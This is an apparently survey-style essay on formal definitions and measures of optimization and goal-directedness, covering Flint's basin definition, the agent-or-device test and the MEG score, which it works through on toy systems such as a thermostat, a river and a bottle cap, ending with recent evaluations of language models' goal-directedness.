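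A river channel is harder to retarget. Suppose someone digs a hole in cell 8 of RIVER that is too deep to fill. Water from cells 8 to 16 ends up there, but water from cells 1 to 7 still runs to the old outlet, so the new target has a basin of only 9 cells. A hole in cell 2 would catch water from 15 cells but would move the end point by only one cell. To move the outlet to cell 16 and keep the whole basin, someone would have to reverse the slope along the entire row.

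Real rivers are sometimes easier to divert. In 1905, floods widened a cut that an irrigation company had made in the bank of the Colorado River. For much of the next two years, most of the river flowed into the Salton Sink, a dry basin in California, instead of the Gulf of California. The cut was far from microscopic, though small compared with its effect, and it worked only because the Salton Sink was already lower than the river. Unlike a thermostat's dial, which can be set to any temperature in its range, a breach can only send a river to low ground that already exists.

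### Why Flint will not call the liver an optimizer

According to *The ground of optimization*, Filan's question about the liver and the bank balance has no answer. A person working to make money forms an optimizing system together with the surrounding economy, because the person can overcome many obstacles on the way to a high bank balance. This system needs the liver, but Flint compares asking whether the liver does the optimizing to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump really makes a car move. Flint would rather drop the concept of an optimizer in such cases and consider only the overall system.

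Filan replied that the liver clearly optimizes something, since it performs its tasks reliably and helps keep the body stable, but that it doesn't optimize its owner's income. Flint's approach can't support that conclusion because it doesn't determine whether individual parts of a system are optimizers. That is a drawback for anyone who wants to know whether a particular component, such as a computer program, is an optimizer.

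A commenter proposed a way to judge parts of a system. An object performs a task if adding it to its surroundings turns them into an optimizing system for that task. A robot passes if adding it means that a vase reliably gets to the right place, and a bottle cap fails because adding it doesn't bring back any water. But the proposal brings back the liver problem. A patient dying of liver failure can't earn money but can after a transplant, so the new liver would count as performing the task of raising the patient's bank balance. The commenter had noticed a similar flaw, which is that accounting software would count as optimizing for correct accounts because it and its human user together form an optimizing system.

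### When is a target smaller than its basin?

Comparing the sizes of two sets is easy in the toy models but not in general. DragonGod objects in *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* that "smaller" makes little sense when there are infinitely many states. A square-root program may return a number within a tiny interval around the right answer, but that interval contains as many real numbers as the whole positive number line.

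DragonGod suggests comparing the sets' probabilities instead of their sizes. This also covers finite cases in which the target set is smaller but the system was more likely to be there anyway. However, it again requires a baseline, which Flint's test had seemed to avoid. If that baseline includes the slope, RIVER again stops counting as optimizing.

The size of the basin also depends on which variables the observer includes in the description. Another commenter pointed out that anyone can add irrelevant variables that always return to zero. If the description of RIVER included ten switches that turned off after one step, it would have 16 × 1,024 starting states and still only one end state. The score would rise from 4 bits to 14, although the water would behave as before.

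With evaporation, the result depends on how arrangements are counted. If an open bottle stands in dry air for long enough, all its water escapes, so all 1,024 arrangements of the ten parcels lead to the one in which every parcel is outside. By this count, the open bottle is an optimizing system whose target is emptiness, and it scores 10 bits. It no longer qualifies if we count the possible positions of individual molecules, because vapour has far more room outside the bottle than inside, so the target contains nearly all the possible arrangements.

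Flint uses this second way of counting to exclude the universe as a whole. The universe is heading for maximum disorder, but disordered states make up almost all of its possible states, so the target is hardly smaller than the basin. The same reasoning could also exclude Flint's own examples. One commenter described a closed box of soil, air and fungal spores. As a mushroom grows, the total disorder in the box increases, which means that the atoms have more possible arrangements at the end than at the start. The same is true of a thermostat and its fuel, and of a river whose motion turns into heat. These systems pass only if the observer chooses to track a few features, such as room temperature or the water's position, and ignore the rest.

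### Answers that arrive in one step

The definition also requires a process that takes time. One commenter described a program that finds the lowest point of a function by algebra. To minimize (x − 3)², for example, it sets the slope, 2(x − 3), equal to zero and solves to get x = 3. This seems to be a clear case of optimization, but the program doesn't produce a series of improving estimates, so there is nothing to push off course and watch recover.

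A defender of the definition replied that the program does have a basin, because the memory location for the answer could contain any number before the program runs and contains 3 afterwards. But the same is true of a program that writes down 3 without solving anything. When the critic asked whether every program with an output was therefore an optimizer, the defender more or less agreed. So the test either excludes a program that solves optimization problems or admits almost every program.

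### Attractors without learning

*Defining optimization* notes that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of an optimizing system, but Flint's is still a common starting point. In a review of *The ground of optimization*, Vanessa Kosoy argues that Flint's definition isn't especially new, because it is the standard notion of an attractor in dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time. Flint acknowledges the connection.

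Kosoy adds that the condition about disturbances is redundant, because a system that is still inside its basin after a push must still reach the target. This is true of THERMOSTAT, where a push only changes the temperature. RIVER's 16 states don't include walls, so a wall across the channel looks like an exception. If the states included the shape of the channel, a blocked channel would be a state outside the basin, and Kosoy's point would hold there too.

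Kosoy's main criticism is that the definition leaves out learning. In Kosoy's view, an agent can steer any of a class of worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. THERMOSTAT and RIVER each follow one fixed rule, so they would be optimizing systems but not agents. Kosoy is concerned with the risks of AI, and worries that a category without learning would also include pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming. These are very different dangers and need very different solutions.

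Flint accepts part of this. A commenter asked whether adding a large black hole to the middle of a galaxy would make the galaxy a system that optimizes for an even larger black hole. Flint said it would, much as a ball rolls down a hill, and concluded that the definition was not yet a good account of agency.

Kosoy also thinks a utility function suits agents better than a fixed set of target states, because it can rank outcomes by degree. Some goals have no final state. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster at any speed, and Flint's own example of a person making money has no upper limit. Flint was open to using a ranking but worried that rankings invented to fit the outcome would let every system pass. A simplicity requirement like Yudkowsky's might prevent this, but Flint thought it "quite dicey" and wanted to keep the idea of a system that returns to its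 course after being disturbed.

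## Agent or device: which description predicts better?

The agent-or-device test, which Orseau and colleagues set out in *Agents and Devices*, allows goals invented to fit the outcome but penalises them. It compares two descriptions of the same record of behaviour. A device description is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, such as "turn right at a wall". An agent description names a goal, and the observer works out what a system with that goal would do. Every physical system can be described both ways, so the test compares how well each kind of description predicts the record, after allowing for all the other rules and goals the observer might have tried.

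### From a record to a probability

The observer starts with a list of rules and gives each one a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. Each rule assigns a probability to the outputs in the record, given the inputs. The device description as a whole then gets the weighted average:

P(record | device) = sum over rules of (weight of the rule × probability of the outputs under it).

Goals need an extra step, because a goal predicts nothing until something connects it to behaviour. Orseau and colleagues assume that the system chooses the best output for its goal most of the time and makes an error with some probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε and so averages over values from 0 to 1:

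P(record | agent) = sum over goals of (weight of the goal × average over ε of the probability of the outputs).

Both descriptions start with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the result:

P(agent | record) = P(record | agent) ÷ [P(record | agent) + P(record | device)].

The weights penalize invented goals. A goal on a list of a hundred starts with a weight of 1/100, so it has to predict the record a hundred times better to make up for that. The 30 coin tosses therefore don't support the hidden mind, because a fair list of goals would include every possible string and give each a tiny weight.

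### Six journeys through a maze

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on an object that moves around a small maze, one square at a time, up, down, left or right. The possible goals were four balloons in different places. The rules could depend on what was directly in front of the object and which way it had last moved.

Each result is a negative log likelihood, −ln P(record | description), where ln is the logarithm to base e (about 2.72). Lower scores are better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds in favor of the lower-scoring description by about 2.72.

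| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Taking a roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Changing balloons on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

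When the object runs in circles, its last move determines its next one, and the device description predicts better by more than 200 million to one. The agent description predicts better, by about 940 to one, when the object goes straight to a balloon.

The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it favoured the agent description by almost 100,000 to one, far more than the perfect route did. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the detours. The odds measure how much evidence there is for a goal, so a long, inefficient route can produce higher odds than a short, efficient one.

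People might say that a wall-following object wants to avoid walls. Orseau and colleagues think this impression fades once someone states the rule, "when there is a wall in front, turn right". They may be right, but avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so the rule only had to predict better than descriptions in which the object was looking for a balloon.

In the fifth journey, the object headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. With a single fixed goal, the agent description scored 92.1, much worse than the device description. Its score improved to 30.3, better than the device description's, when Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. For a system that never changes its goal, allowing for changes adds at most ln(t + 1) to the score, or only about 4.6 points after 100 steps.

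The test compares only two descriptions, so it cannot return "neither". For the random journey, it put the probability of a device at 92%. But assuming that all four moves were equally likely every time would have scored 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either description.

The formula also treats errors crudely, as random and independent, although people often repeat the same mistake. A chess player who falls for the same trap in every game is still trying to win, but a simple rule would predict the mistake better than the formula, which treats each occurrence as independent. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) warns that repeated mistakes of this kind mislead any method that assumes random error. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) replaces this model of errors with one derived from the principle of maximum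 entropy. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues also tried their test only in small mazes like this one.

### Rules that plan and goals that copy

With four balloons, the list of possible rules and goals is short, but a general version of the test would need weights for every possible rule and goal. An obvious candidate is the Solomonoff prior, which treats each hypothesis as a computer program and halves its weight for every extra bit of length, so simple hypotheses start with most of the weight.

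This prior nearly erases the distinction between agents and devices, because either description can be translated into the other by adding a fixed number of bits. A device's rule can be any program, including one that stores a goal, plans how to reach it and outputs the next step. If the planning code takes 200 bits, every goal has a matching rule that is only about 200 bits longer. Similarly, any rule can be turned into the goal of producing exactly that rule's outputs. The advantage of one description over the other therefore never exceeds a constant, however long the observer watches.

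McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a related result, that any deterministic behaviour is the uniquely best behaviour under some description that combines a goal with beliefs about the world. An observer can construct such a description by supposing the system believes that any other output would permanently destroy its chance of success. In RIVER, for example, the observer could suppose the water believes that a single step uphill would make success impossible. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such attributions are rarely useful, but they think the result is a challenge for attempts to detect agents from behaviour alone, and they cite the agent-or-device test as one such attempt.

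They also deny that mechanical and goal descriptions compete, since both can correctly explain the same behaviour. Bayes' rule normally compares hypotheses of which only one is true. The test can avoid this objection if we read its result as comparing how well the two descriptions predict, and Orseau and colleagues do present it as a measure of how much sense it makes to a particular observer to call something an agent. On that reading, a 90% probability for "agent" doesn't mean there is a 10% chance of being wrong about what the system is.

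To keep the two descriptions apart, Orseau and colleagues weight rules by a speed prior, which penalizes slow programs as well as long ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first speed prior in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a variant in which each program has

weight = 2^(−length in bits) ÷ number of steps it takes to run.

The speed prior penalizes a program by one bit each time its running time doubles, the same penalty as for making the program one bit longer. Suppose a rule plans by checking every sequence of 20 two-way choices. It has to check about a million sequences, which adds a penalty of roughly 20 bits. Looking 30 choices ahead adds roughly 30. The agent description avoids this penalty because a goal is weighted by its simplicity, and the time spent planning isn't counted. The speed prior therefore helps the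 agent description most where planning is hard. It does little for a thermostat, because finding the best output only requires comparing two numbers.

It also doesn't stop a goal from copying a rule by rewarding whichever action the rule would choose. Such a copy can run almost as fast as the original. A planner that tested every possible action would have to run the rule again for each one, but Armstrong and Mindermann describe a shortcut in which the planner detects goals of this form and runs the rule only once. Orseau and colleagues handle copied goals with a separate penalty on agent descriptions. The penalty also applies to genuine goals, so its size can decide a close case.

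No program can compute the Solomonoff prior, and Filan and colleagues show that their prior can't be computed in polynomial time, the usual standard for a feasible calculation. Anyone who applies the test therefore has to choose a manageable list of rules and goals, and in the toy models the result depends heavily on that choice.

### The thermostat's knife edge

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" between the two descriptions, and we can use their formulas to locate that edge exactly. Once the room in THERMOSTAT has settled, its temperature alternates between 8 and 9. In twenty readings, ten are at 8, below the setpoint, with the heater on, and ten are at 9 with the heater off.

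The device description treats the two sides of the setpoint as separate situations and learns what the heater does in each. Before the first reading below the setpoint, "on" and "off" are equally likely, so the correct output gets a probability of 1/2. The second gets 2/3, the third gets 3/4, and the tenth gets 10/11. Multiplied together, these come to 1/11. The other side gives the same figure, so

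P(record | device) = 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121.

The goal of keeping the room at the setpoint already determines the best output above and below it. Only the system's error rate remains to be learned, and all 20 readings are evidence about it. The probabilities rise from 1/2 to 20/21 in a single sequence, and their product is 1/21.

If this were the only goal on the list, the agent description would win by 121 to 21, which makes the probability of an agent 85%. But suppose the list contains N equally weighted goals and only this one fits. Then

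P(record | agent) = 1/(21 × N).

With five goals, this is 1/105, and the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 54%. With six, it is 1/126, and the probability falls to 49%. Adding a sixth goal that the thermostat doesn't have changes its classification from agent to device.

A natural list for THERMOSTAT has 15 goals, one for each setpoint from 2 to 16. Each wrong setpoint predicts only half the readings correctly, so it contributes almost nothing. The agent description gets about 1/315, and the probability that the thermostat is a device is 72%. But the two descriptions are tied after 57 readings, and the agent description leads after 58, although the thermostat's behavior hasn't changed.

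The agent description gains over time because the formulas estimate a rule's error rate separately on each side of the setpoint, but estimate a goal's only once. Suppose rules also had a single error rate. There are four possible rules for two situations: always on, always off, on only below the setpoint, and on only at or above it. The correct rule would get 1/21. So would its opposite, because a rule that is wrong every time predicts perfectly if its error rate is 1. Each has a weight of 1/4, so the device description would get about 1/42. The agent description would then tie if there were two goals and lose if there were more, and watching for longer would make no difference. This is close to Bennett's objection to giving a thermostat a goal.

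Opposites cause the same problem among goals. The goal of driving the room away from the setpoint predicts every output wrongly, but averaging over all error rates gives it a score of 1/21, the same as the correct goal. Including it doubles the agent description's score, so the verdict changes between 11 and 12 goals instead of between 5 and 6. A goal that nobody would attribute to a thermostat therefore makes the thermostat look more like an agent. Excluding error rates above one half would remove the opposite goal, but it would also almost double the correct goal's score, so the verdict would still change between 11 and 12 goals.

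Armstrong and Mindermann show that this ambiguity is general. For any goal and any way of pursuing it, the opposite goal and the opposite way of pursuing it produce the same behaviour, and the second description is about as simple as the first. In one of their examples, a poker player, Alice, calls when she could have folded. Two explanations fit her decision equally well. She may want Bob's money and think her cards are good enough to win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and infer from his confident play that he has the better hand. Reading the procedure in her head might show which explanation is right, but the agent-or-device test uses only behaviour.

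### Water at a closed gate

Water that starts in cell 16 of RIVER makes 15 moves to the left. If the observer treats all the cells alike, a single rule covers every move, and the device description scores 1/16. The goal of reaching the outlet predicts the same moves and also scores 1/16, but the observer then divides by the number of goals. No other goal can score higher, so the agent description can at most tie. If there are ten goals and only one fits, the device description scores ten times as high as the agent description.

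This result depends on the observer having a concept such as "downhill". An observer who treated each cell as a separate situation would have to learn 15 rules from one visit each, and the device description would get only 1/32,768. With each of the 16 cells as a possible goal, the agent description would get at least 1/256, which is at least 128 times as much. A prior over all programs would avoid this mistake, because "always move left" is a very short program.

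The two descriptions lead to more clearly different predictions when an obstacle blocks the water. Suppose that, after seven moves, the water has reached cell 9 and someone closes a gate between cells 9 and 8. The only other way to the outlet is a long side channel that starts back at cell 16. An agent that knew the map and wanted to reach the outlet would turn back, but the water keeps pushing left against the gate for the next 20 steps.

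The rule "push left" fits all 27 outputs and scores 1/28. The goal of reaching the outlet fits the first seven and fails on the other 20, so its score is lower by a factor of 888,030. Even if that is the only goal on the list, the scores favor describing the river as a device by almost 900,000 to one. Real water would pool behind the gate and might spill over the top, but it would still be following the same local rule and would not first go back uphill.

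William James (1918), in *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, used this kind of contrast to mark the boundary of the mental. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, the filings press against the card forever and never go round it. Romeo moves towards Juliet just as directly, but if a wall separates them, he soon finds a way over it. Bubbles rising through water stay trapped under an upturned jar, while a frog in the same position explores until it finds the rim and escapes. The filings follow a fixed path and may or may not reach the end, whereas with Romeo, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed", and the path can change indefinitely.

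A single detour is weak evidence of agency, though, because a rule can include it. James describes a headless frog that wipes acid off its right knee with its right foot. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes argued that a mere mechanism wouldn't do this, since pulling the trigger for a gun's empty barrel doesn't fire the other barrel. But "use the right foot, or the left if the right is missing" is a rule that covers only two situations, so on this test the frog is in the same position as the thermostat.

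The agent description does better for Romeo because he meets varied obstacles. Suppose he meets five kinds of obstacle, ten times each, and always makes the better of two choices. If each obstacle needs its own rule, the device description gives his choices a probability of 1/11⁵, or 1/161,051. A single goal covers all 50 choices and gives them a probability of 1/51, so the agent description predicts better unless it has to include more than 3,157 equally weighted goals. Unlike the thermostat's lead, this advantage survives if the rules share a single error rate. The five obstacles then allow 32 possible sets of rules, and the two descriptions tie if Romeo's goal is one of 16 equally weighted goals. Each new kind of obstacle doubles the number of goals needed for a tie. A thermostat faces only two situations, however long it runs, so it never gains this advantage.

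### A cap with nothing to choose

CAP's only output is to block the neck of the bottle, so every rule and every goal gives its behaviour a probability of 1, as do both averages. The probability that CAP is an agent stays at its starting value of one half however long the observer watches, because its behaviour provides no evidence either way. The thermostat with six goals scored almost the same, 49%, but its two descriptions had each predicted 20 uncertain outputs about equally well.

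The test classifies the cap more clearly if the observer lists coming loose as a second possible output. Twenty steps of staying in place then give the rule "stay in place" a probability of 1/21. As with the river, the goal of keeping water in the bottle can equal that probability but not exceed it. If that goal is one of ten and the only one that fits, the test favors calling the cap a device by ten to one.

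## Goal-directedness scores: how far does a goal beat chance?

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) compares a goal with chance, rather than with a rule as the agent-or-device test does. Matt MacDermott, James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt define MEG in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, and they also start from Dennett. They treat a system as goal-directed to the extent that supposing it has a goal helps an observer predict its decisions. MEG scores this on a continuous scale, with no threshold for agency.

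### A mouse that usually finds the cheese

In the simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right. It sees where the cheese is, then moves towards or away from it. To score the mouse, an observer first draws a causal model, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The position of the cheese affects the mouse's move, and both affect whether the mouse gets the cheese. The observer then labels the move as the decision and getting the cheese as the target, and proposes a utility function, such as +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

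The utility function shows what a perfect mouse would do, but a mouse can want cheese and be bad at getting it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore make a separate prediction for every level of success the mouse could attain. Each prediction is a policy, which gives the probability of each move in each situation. At each level they choose the policy with the highest entropy, which means the most random one, so that they assume nothing about the mouse except how well it does. For a single decision, these policies all have the form

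probability of a move = e^(β × expected utility of that move) ÷ (the same expression summed over all moves).

The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it gets closer to perfect. A negative β describes a mouse that tends to avoid the cheese. The score uses whichever β predicts the real mouse best:

MEG = average of ln(probability of the actual decision at the best β) − ln(1 ÷ number of options).

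The last term is the result of a uniform guess. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β is ln 2, which gives the right move a probability of 2 ÷ (2 + ½), or 0.8. The average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50, compared with ln ½, or −0.69, for a uniform guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats, which is a little over a quarter of the maximum. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69, because its moves are perfectly predictable and their average log probability is zero.

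### Bounds, scale and influence

MEG can't be negative, because the available predictions always include the random policy, which does exactly as well as a uniform guess. The highest possible score for one decision is the logarithm of the number of options, and scores for several decisions add up. A system reaches this maximum if there is a single best choice each time and it always makes that choice. If two choices are equally good, you can't predict from the goal which one the system will make, so the score is lower.

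Changing the unit or zero point of the utility function does not change the MEG score. It can change the result of an older method for inferring goals from behaviour if an observer plugs in a utility function as it is, which amounts to fixing β at 1. The mouse that always gets the cheese would then have an average log probability of −0.13. Doubling all the utilities would raise this to −0.018, even though the mouse behaved the same way. In MEG, the best β adjusts to cancel the doubling.

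The score also stays the same if all the utilities are multiplied by −1, so a system that always makes the worst choice gets the maximum score too. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely a performance is to be an accident. For example, a student who answers every question wrong in a long true-or-false exam probably knows the material. They add that anyone who dislikes this result can make the score negative for policies that do worse than random ones.

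The third property is that a system scores zero for any target it can't affect. Every policy then achieves the same utility, so the most random policy is the only prediction available. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that when a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, every strategy is equally good, so looking for cheese is indistinguishable from wandering at random. They accept that the score is zero but point out that zero is also the highest score available, which makes all behaviour equally goal-directed. This is less troubling if, as MacDermott and colleagues hold, a zero means only that there is no evidence of a goal. But a mouse searching hard for cheese that isn't there does have a goal, and MEG misses it unless the observer chooses another target.

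### A windy cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried their measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and gets 10 points for being in the goal square at the top right. It loses 10 points on the cliff squares along the top row and one point anywhere else. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of blowing it an extra square up, so the shortest route is dangerous.

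The first experiment varied the quality of the policy by replacing some of the best moves with random ones. With one move in ten chosen at random, the policy scored 2.4 nats for the goal of earning these points. With half the moves random it scored 0.20, and with seven in ten it scored almost zero. The score should fall as more moves are random, but the initial drop is surprisingly large, since a policy with no random moves scored 37.8 in the second experiment. This is probably because the maximum entropy policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas the random moves were as likely to lead off the cliff as to waste a step. Orseau and colleagues assume that agents make this indiscriminate kind of error, so the two tests model clumsy agents differently.

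An observer who doesn't know the goal can search through a class of utility functions and keep the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this with a small neural network that assigned a utility to each square. For the policy with one random move in ten, the search found a utility function that scored 26.1, over ten times the score for the points the policy was designed to earn. So a high score shows that some goal fits the behaviour, but that goal may not be the one that produced it. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of artificial agents, defines its agents with this kind of measure and gives the same warning.

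In the second experiment, every policy was optimal, but the task got easier as the goal region grew from one square to four. The score for the stated goal fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9. When more policies reach a goal, reaching it is weaker evidence that a system was aiming for it. The search over unknown goals gave scores between 32 and 36 throughout, because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it well. For the one-square goal, the search gave 34.3, below the true goal's 37.8. The search improves its utility function step by step and can stop before it reaches the best one, so its scores are lower bounds.

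### The toy models at the ceiling

In these calculations, the decision is the system's output at each step and the target is the state that immediately follows. The scores are in nats per decision.

| System | Options | Utility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Heater on or off | Highest at 8 and 9, lower further away | 0.69 |
| Thermostat wired backwards | Heater on or off | Highest at 8 and 9, lower further away | 0.69 |
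| River | Left or right | Rises towards the outlet | 0.69 |
| Cap | One position | Rises with water in the bottle | 0 |
| Cap | Sealed or open | Rises with water in the bottle | 0.69 |

The thermostat scores ln 2, the maximum for two options, because one output is always better and the thermostat always produces it. The backwards thermostat heats the room when the temperature is 9 or above and lets it cool when it is below 9, so the temperature rises to 16 or falls to 1. It always produces the worse output, so its behavior is just as predictable as the normal thermostat's.

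A slightly different utility function, based on the distance from exactly 9, halves the working thermostat's score. When the room is at 9, switching the heater on leads to 10 and switching it off leads to 8. Both are one degree away, so we can't predict the output from the goal. Since a settled room spends half its time at 9, the average score is 0.35. The backwards thermostat would score twice that under the original utility function.

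Water flowing from cell 9 to the outlet makes eight moves and scores 8 × ln 2 nats, or 8 bits. This equals its optimization power when the baseline was flat ground, because a uniform guess gives each move a probability of one half.

The bottle cap scores zero if its only option is to block the neck, since there is nothing to predict. If the observer lists "open" as a second option, a cap that stays sealed scores as much as the thermostat. Listing more positions that let water out raises the score further. With 2²⁰ positions, only one of which seals the bottle, the cap would score 20 bits for one decision, as much as the thermostat scores for twenty. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a score can depend in this way on whether the observer uses a two-valued variable or a finer one.

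### Why the river scores as high as the thermostat

The thermostat and the river each follow a fixed rule, and a simple goal predicts exactly what that rule produces. Once a goal predicts every decision correctly, the score can't rise any further. The agent-or-device test classified the river as a device because the rule "push left" predicted its movements as well as the goal did, without the penalty for picking one goal from a list. MEG compares a goal only with a uniform guess, which a correct rule beats by just as much as a correct goal does.

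The problem gets worse when the observer has to search for an unknown goal. In RIVER, 15 cells offer a choice between pushing left and pushing right, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible rules. Suppose utility can be any function of the cell the water enters next. The observer can then explain a move from cell 5 to cell 4 by giving cell 4 a higher utility than cell 6. Each of the 15 choices compares a different pair of cells, and the comparisons never form a cycle, so the observer can find utilities that satisfy all of them. Every one of the 32,768 rules therefore gets the maximum score, including rules that send water back and forth between two cells forever.

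Abel and colleagues describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which an observer can interpret as having that goal. Similarly, in THERMOSTAT, a heater that is stuck on gets the maximum score for the goal of making the room as hot as possible.

MacDermott and colleagues know that some utility function will fit any policy if the range of allowed functions is wide enough. To guard against this, they define utility over variables that exclude the system's own actions. This doesn't help in RIVER, where the next cell reveals which way the water moved. They mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative. That would lower the scores of most of the 32,768 rules, but "closer to the outlet is better" is about as simple as a utility function can be, so the river would still score about as high as the thermostat.

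A closed gate separates the water from an agent that knows the map. In the earlier example, the water made seven moves to cell 9 and then pushed against a closed gate for 20 steps, although a side channel led to the outlet from cell 16. Suppose each move gets 1 point of utility if it shortens the remaining route and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew the map would make the correct move all 27 times and score 0.69 per decision. The water makes the correct move only 7 times and scores 0.12. Even the 0.12 is misleading, because the best β is negative, which means the water gets that score for avoiding the outlet. An observer who had watched only while the gate was open would have given both the same score.

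MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on circumstances. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they act differently at the start and so spend their time in different places. The researchers suggest that testing a system under deliberate changes to its environment might separate true goals from those that happen to fit its behaviour. Even the basic calculation requires running other policies in the environment, so a record of behaviour isn't enough.

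### From bank balances back to chemistry

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves a theorem relevant to Filan's liver example. If a decision affects a later variable only through an intermediate one, and nothing else connects the decision to the later variable, then the system's score for the intermediate variable, allowing any utility function over it, is at least as high as its score for the later one. For example, someone working towards a result next week will look at least as goal-directed about the state of things tomorrow.

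If the liver affects its owner's bank balance only through health, it therefore scores at least as high for health as for money. This agrees with the commenters who wanted to call it an optimizer of health. But the theorem also applies to each earlier link in the chain, so the score never falls as we move back towards the liver's own output. Any system that behaves deterministically gets the maximum score for producing its own actions, provided the utility functions are flexible enough. MEG can explain why money is a poor choice of goal for a liver, but not why we should choose health over the liver's own output.

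Rajcic and Søgaard raise the related problem of how narrowly to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just the protein in it. Judging by CliffWorld, MEG tends to give a narrower goal a higher score if it fits the behaviour equally well, because fewer policies achieve it. An observer could use this to choose the narrower goal, but a mouse that always takes the nearest cheese may still want any cheese.

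Moving the target further into the future can reduce the score to zero. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Since every move has the same result, no move is evidence that the mouse was heading for the black hole. Whether MEG gives zero here depends on how the observer models the mouse's influence. Rajcic and Søgaard regard this dependence as part of the problem and conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective.

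The slope in RIVER works like the black hole. If water in cell 9 moved one step right, it would still end up in cell 1, so that decision scores zero when the target is the water's final resting place. The same is true of a settled thermostat. If the heater gives one wrong output and then works normally, the temperature two steps later is the same as it would have been. Systems that recover from disturbances score better on Flint's test, but recovery also makes each decision matter less to the eventual outcome, which gives MEG less evidence.

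MEG also requires a diagram without loops. In the example of two mice, each mouse sees the other's decision and responds to it at the same time, so the arrows between them run in both directions. An observer can sometimes remove the loop by spreading the decisions over time, or by treating the second mouse's policy as a fixed part of the first one's environment. But then the score won't reflect how the second mouse would change its strategy in response to the first.

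### Measures that allow for ability

A system may do badly because it lacks ability rather than because it lacks a goal. MEG handles low success rates by varying β, but it still gives a clumsy mouse a lower score than a skilful one that wants the cheese no more. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a system's performance with what it could achieve by using its abilities fully:

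goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (best performance with its abilities − random performance).

A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, and a score below 0 means it does worse than random choices would. Suppose each decision in a settled room gets 1 point if it keeps the temperature at 8 or 9, and 0 otherwise. Random choices then average half a point. The working thermostat scores 1 and the backwards one scores −1. Now suppose the heater is too weak to bring a draughty room up to the band, and we measure performance by how close the temperature gets to the band. A thermostat that keeps this heater on scores 1 because it does as well as its heater allows, although the room never reaches the target that Flint's test requires.

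This formula distinguishes the two thermostats from each other, but it doesn't distinguish the thermostat from the river, which also scores 1 if the observer assumes that the water could have gone either way. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that taking ability into account might deal with their example of a stone that supposedly craves cheese but can't move. But if the stone has only one option, its best, actual and random performances are equal, so the formula gives 0 ÷ 0. CAP with a single position has the same problem.

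Everitt and colleagues applied the formula to language models in a simulated world of blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. The researchers first tested how accurately each model estimated a block's height when it had no other task. They then simulated the towers it would have built with that accuracy and compared them with the towers it actually built. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

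The commentary *GDM paper* notes that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored over 95%, and that the method works only when a task splits cleanly into parts whose results predict the whole. Both models were available in early 2025, so the test already left little room for improvement by then.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the internals as well as the behaviour of a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, that was asked to reach a goal square in a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change the model's performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout. But when the researchers added a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained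 a useless key, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Counting correct moves towards the goal square would miss that preference, because both routes are correct.

They also trained probes, small programs that extract information from a model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the positions of the model and the goal. The model's actions broadly agreed with this map, so some of its mistakes may come from an inaccurate map of the grid rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

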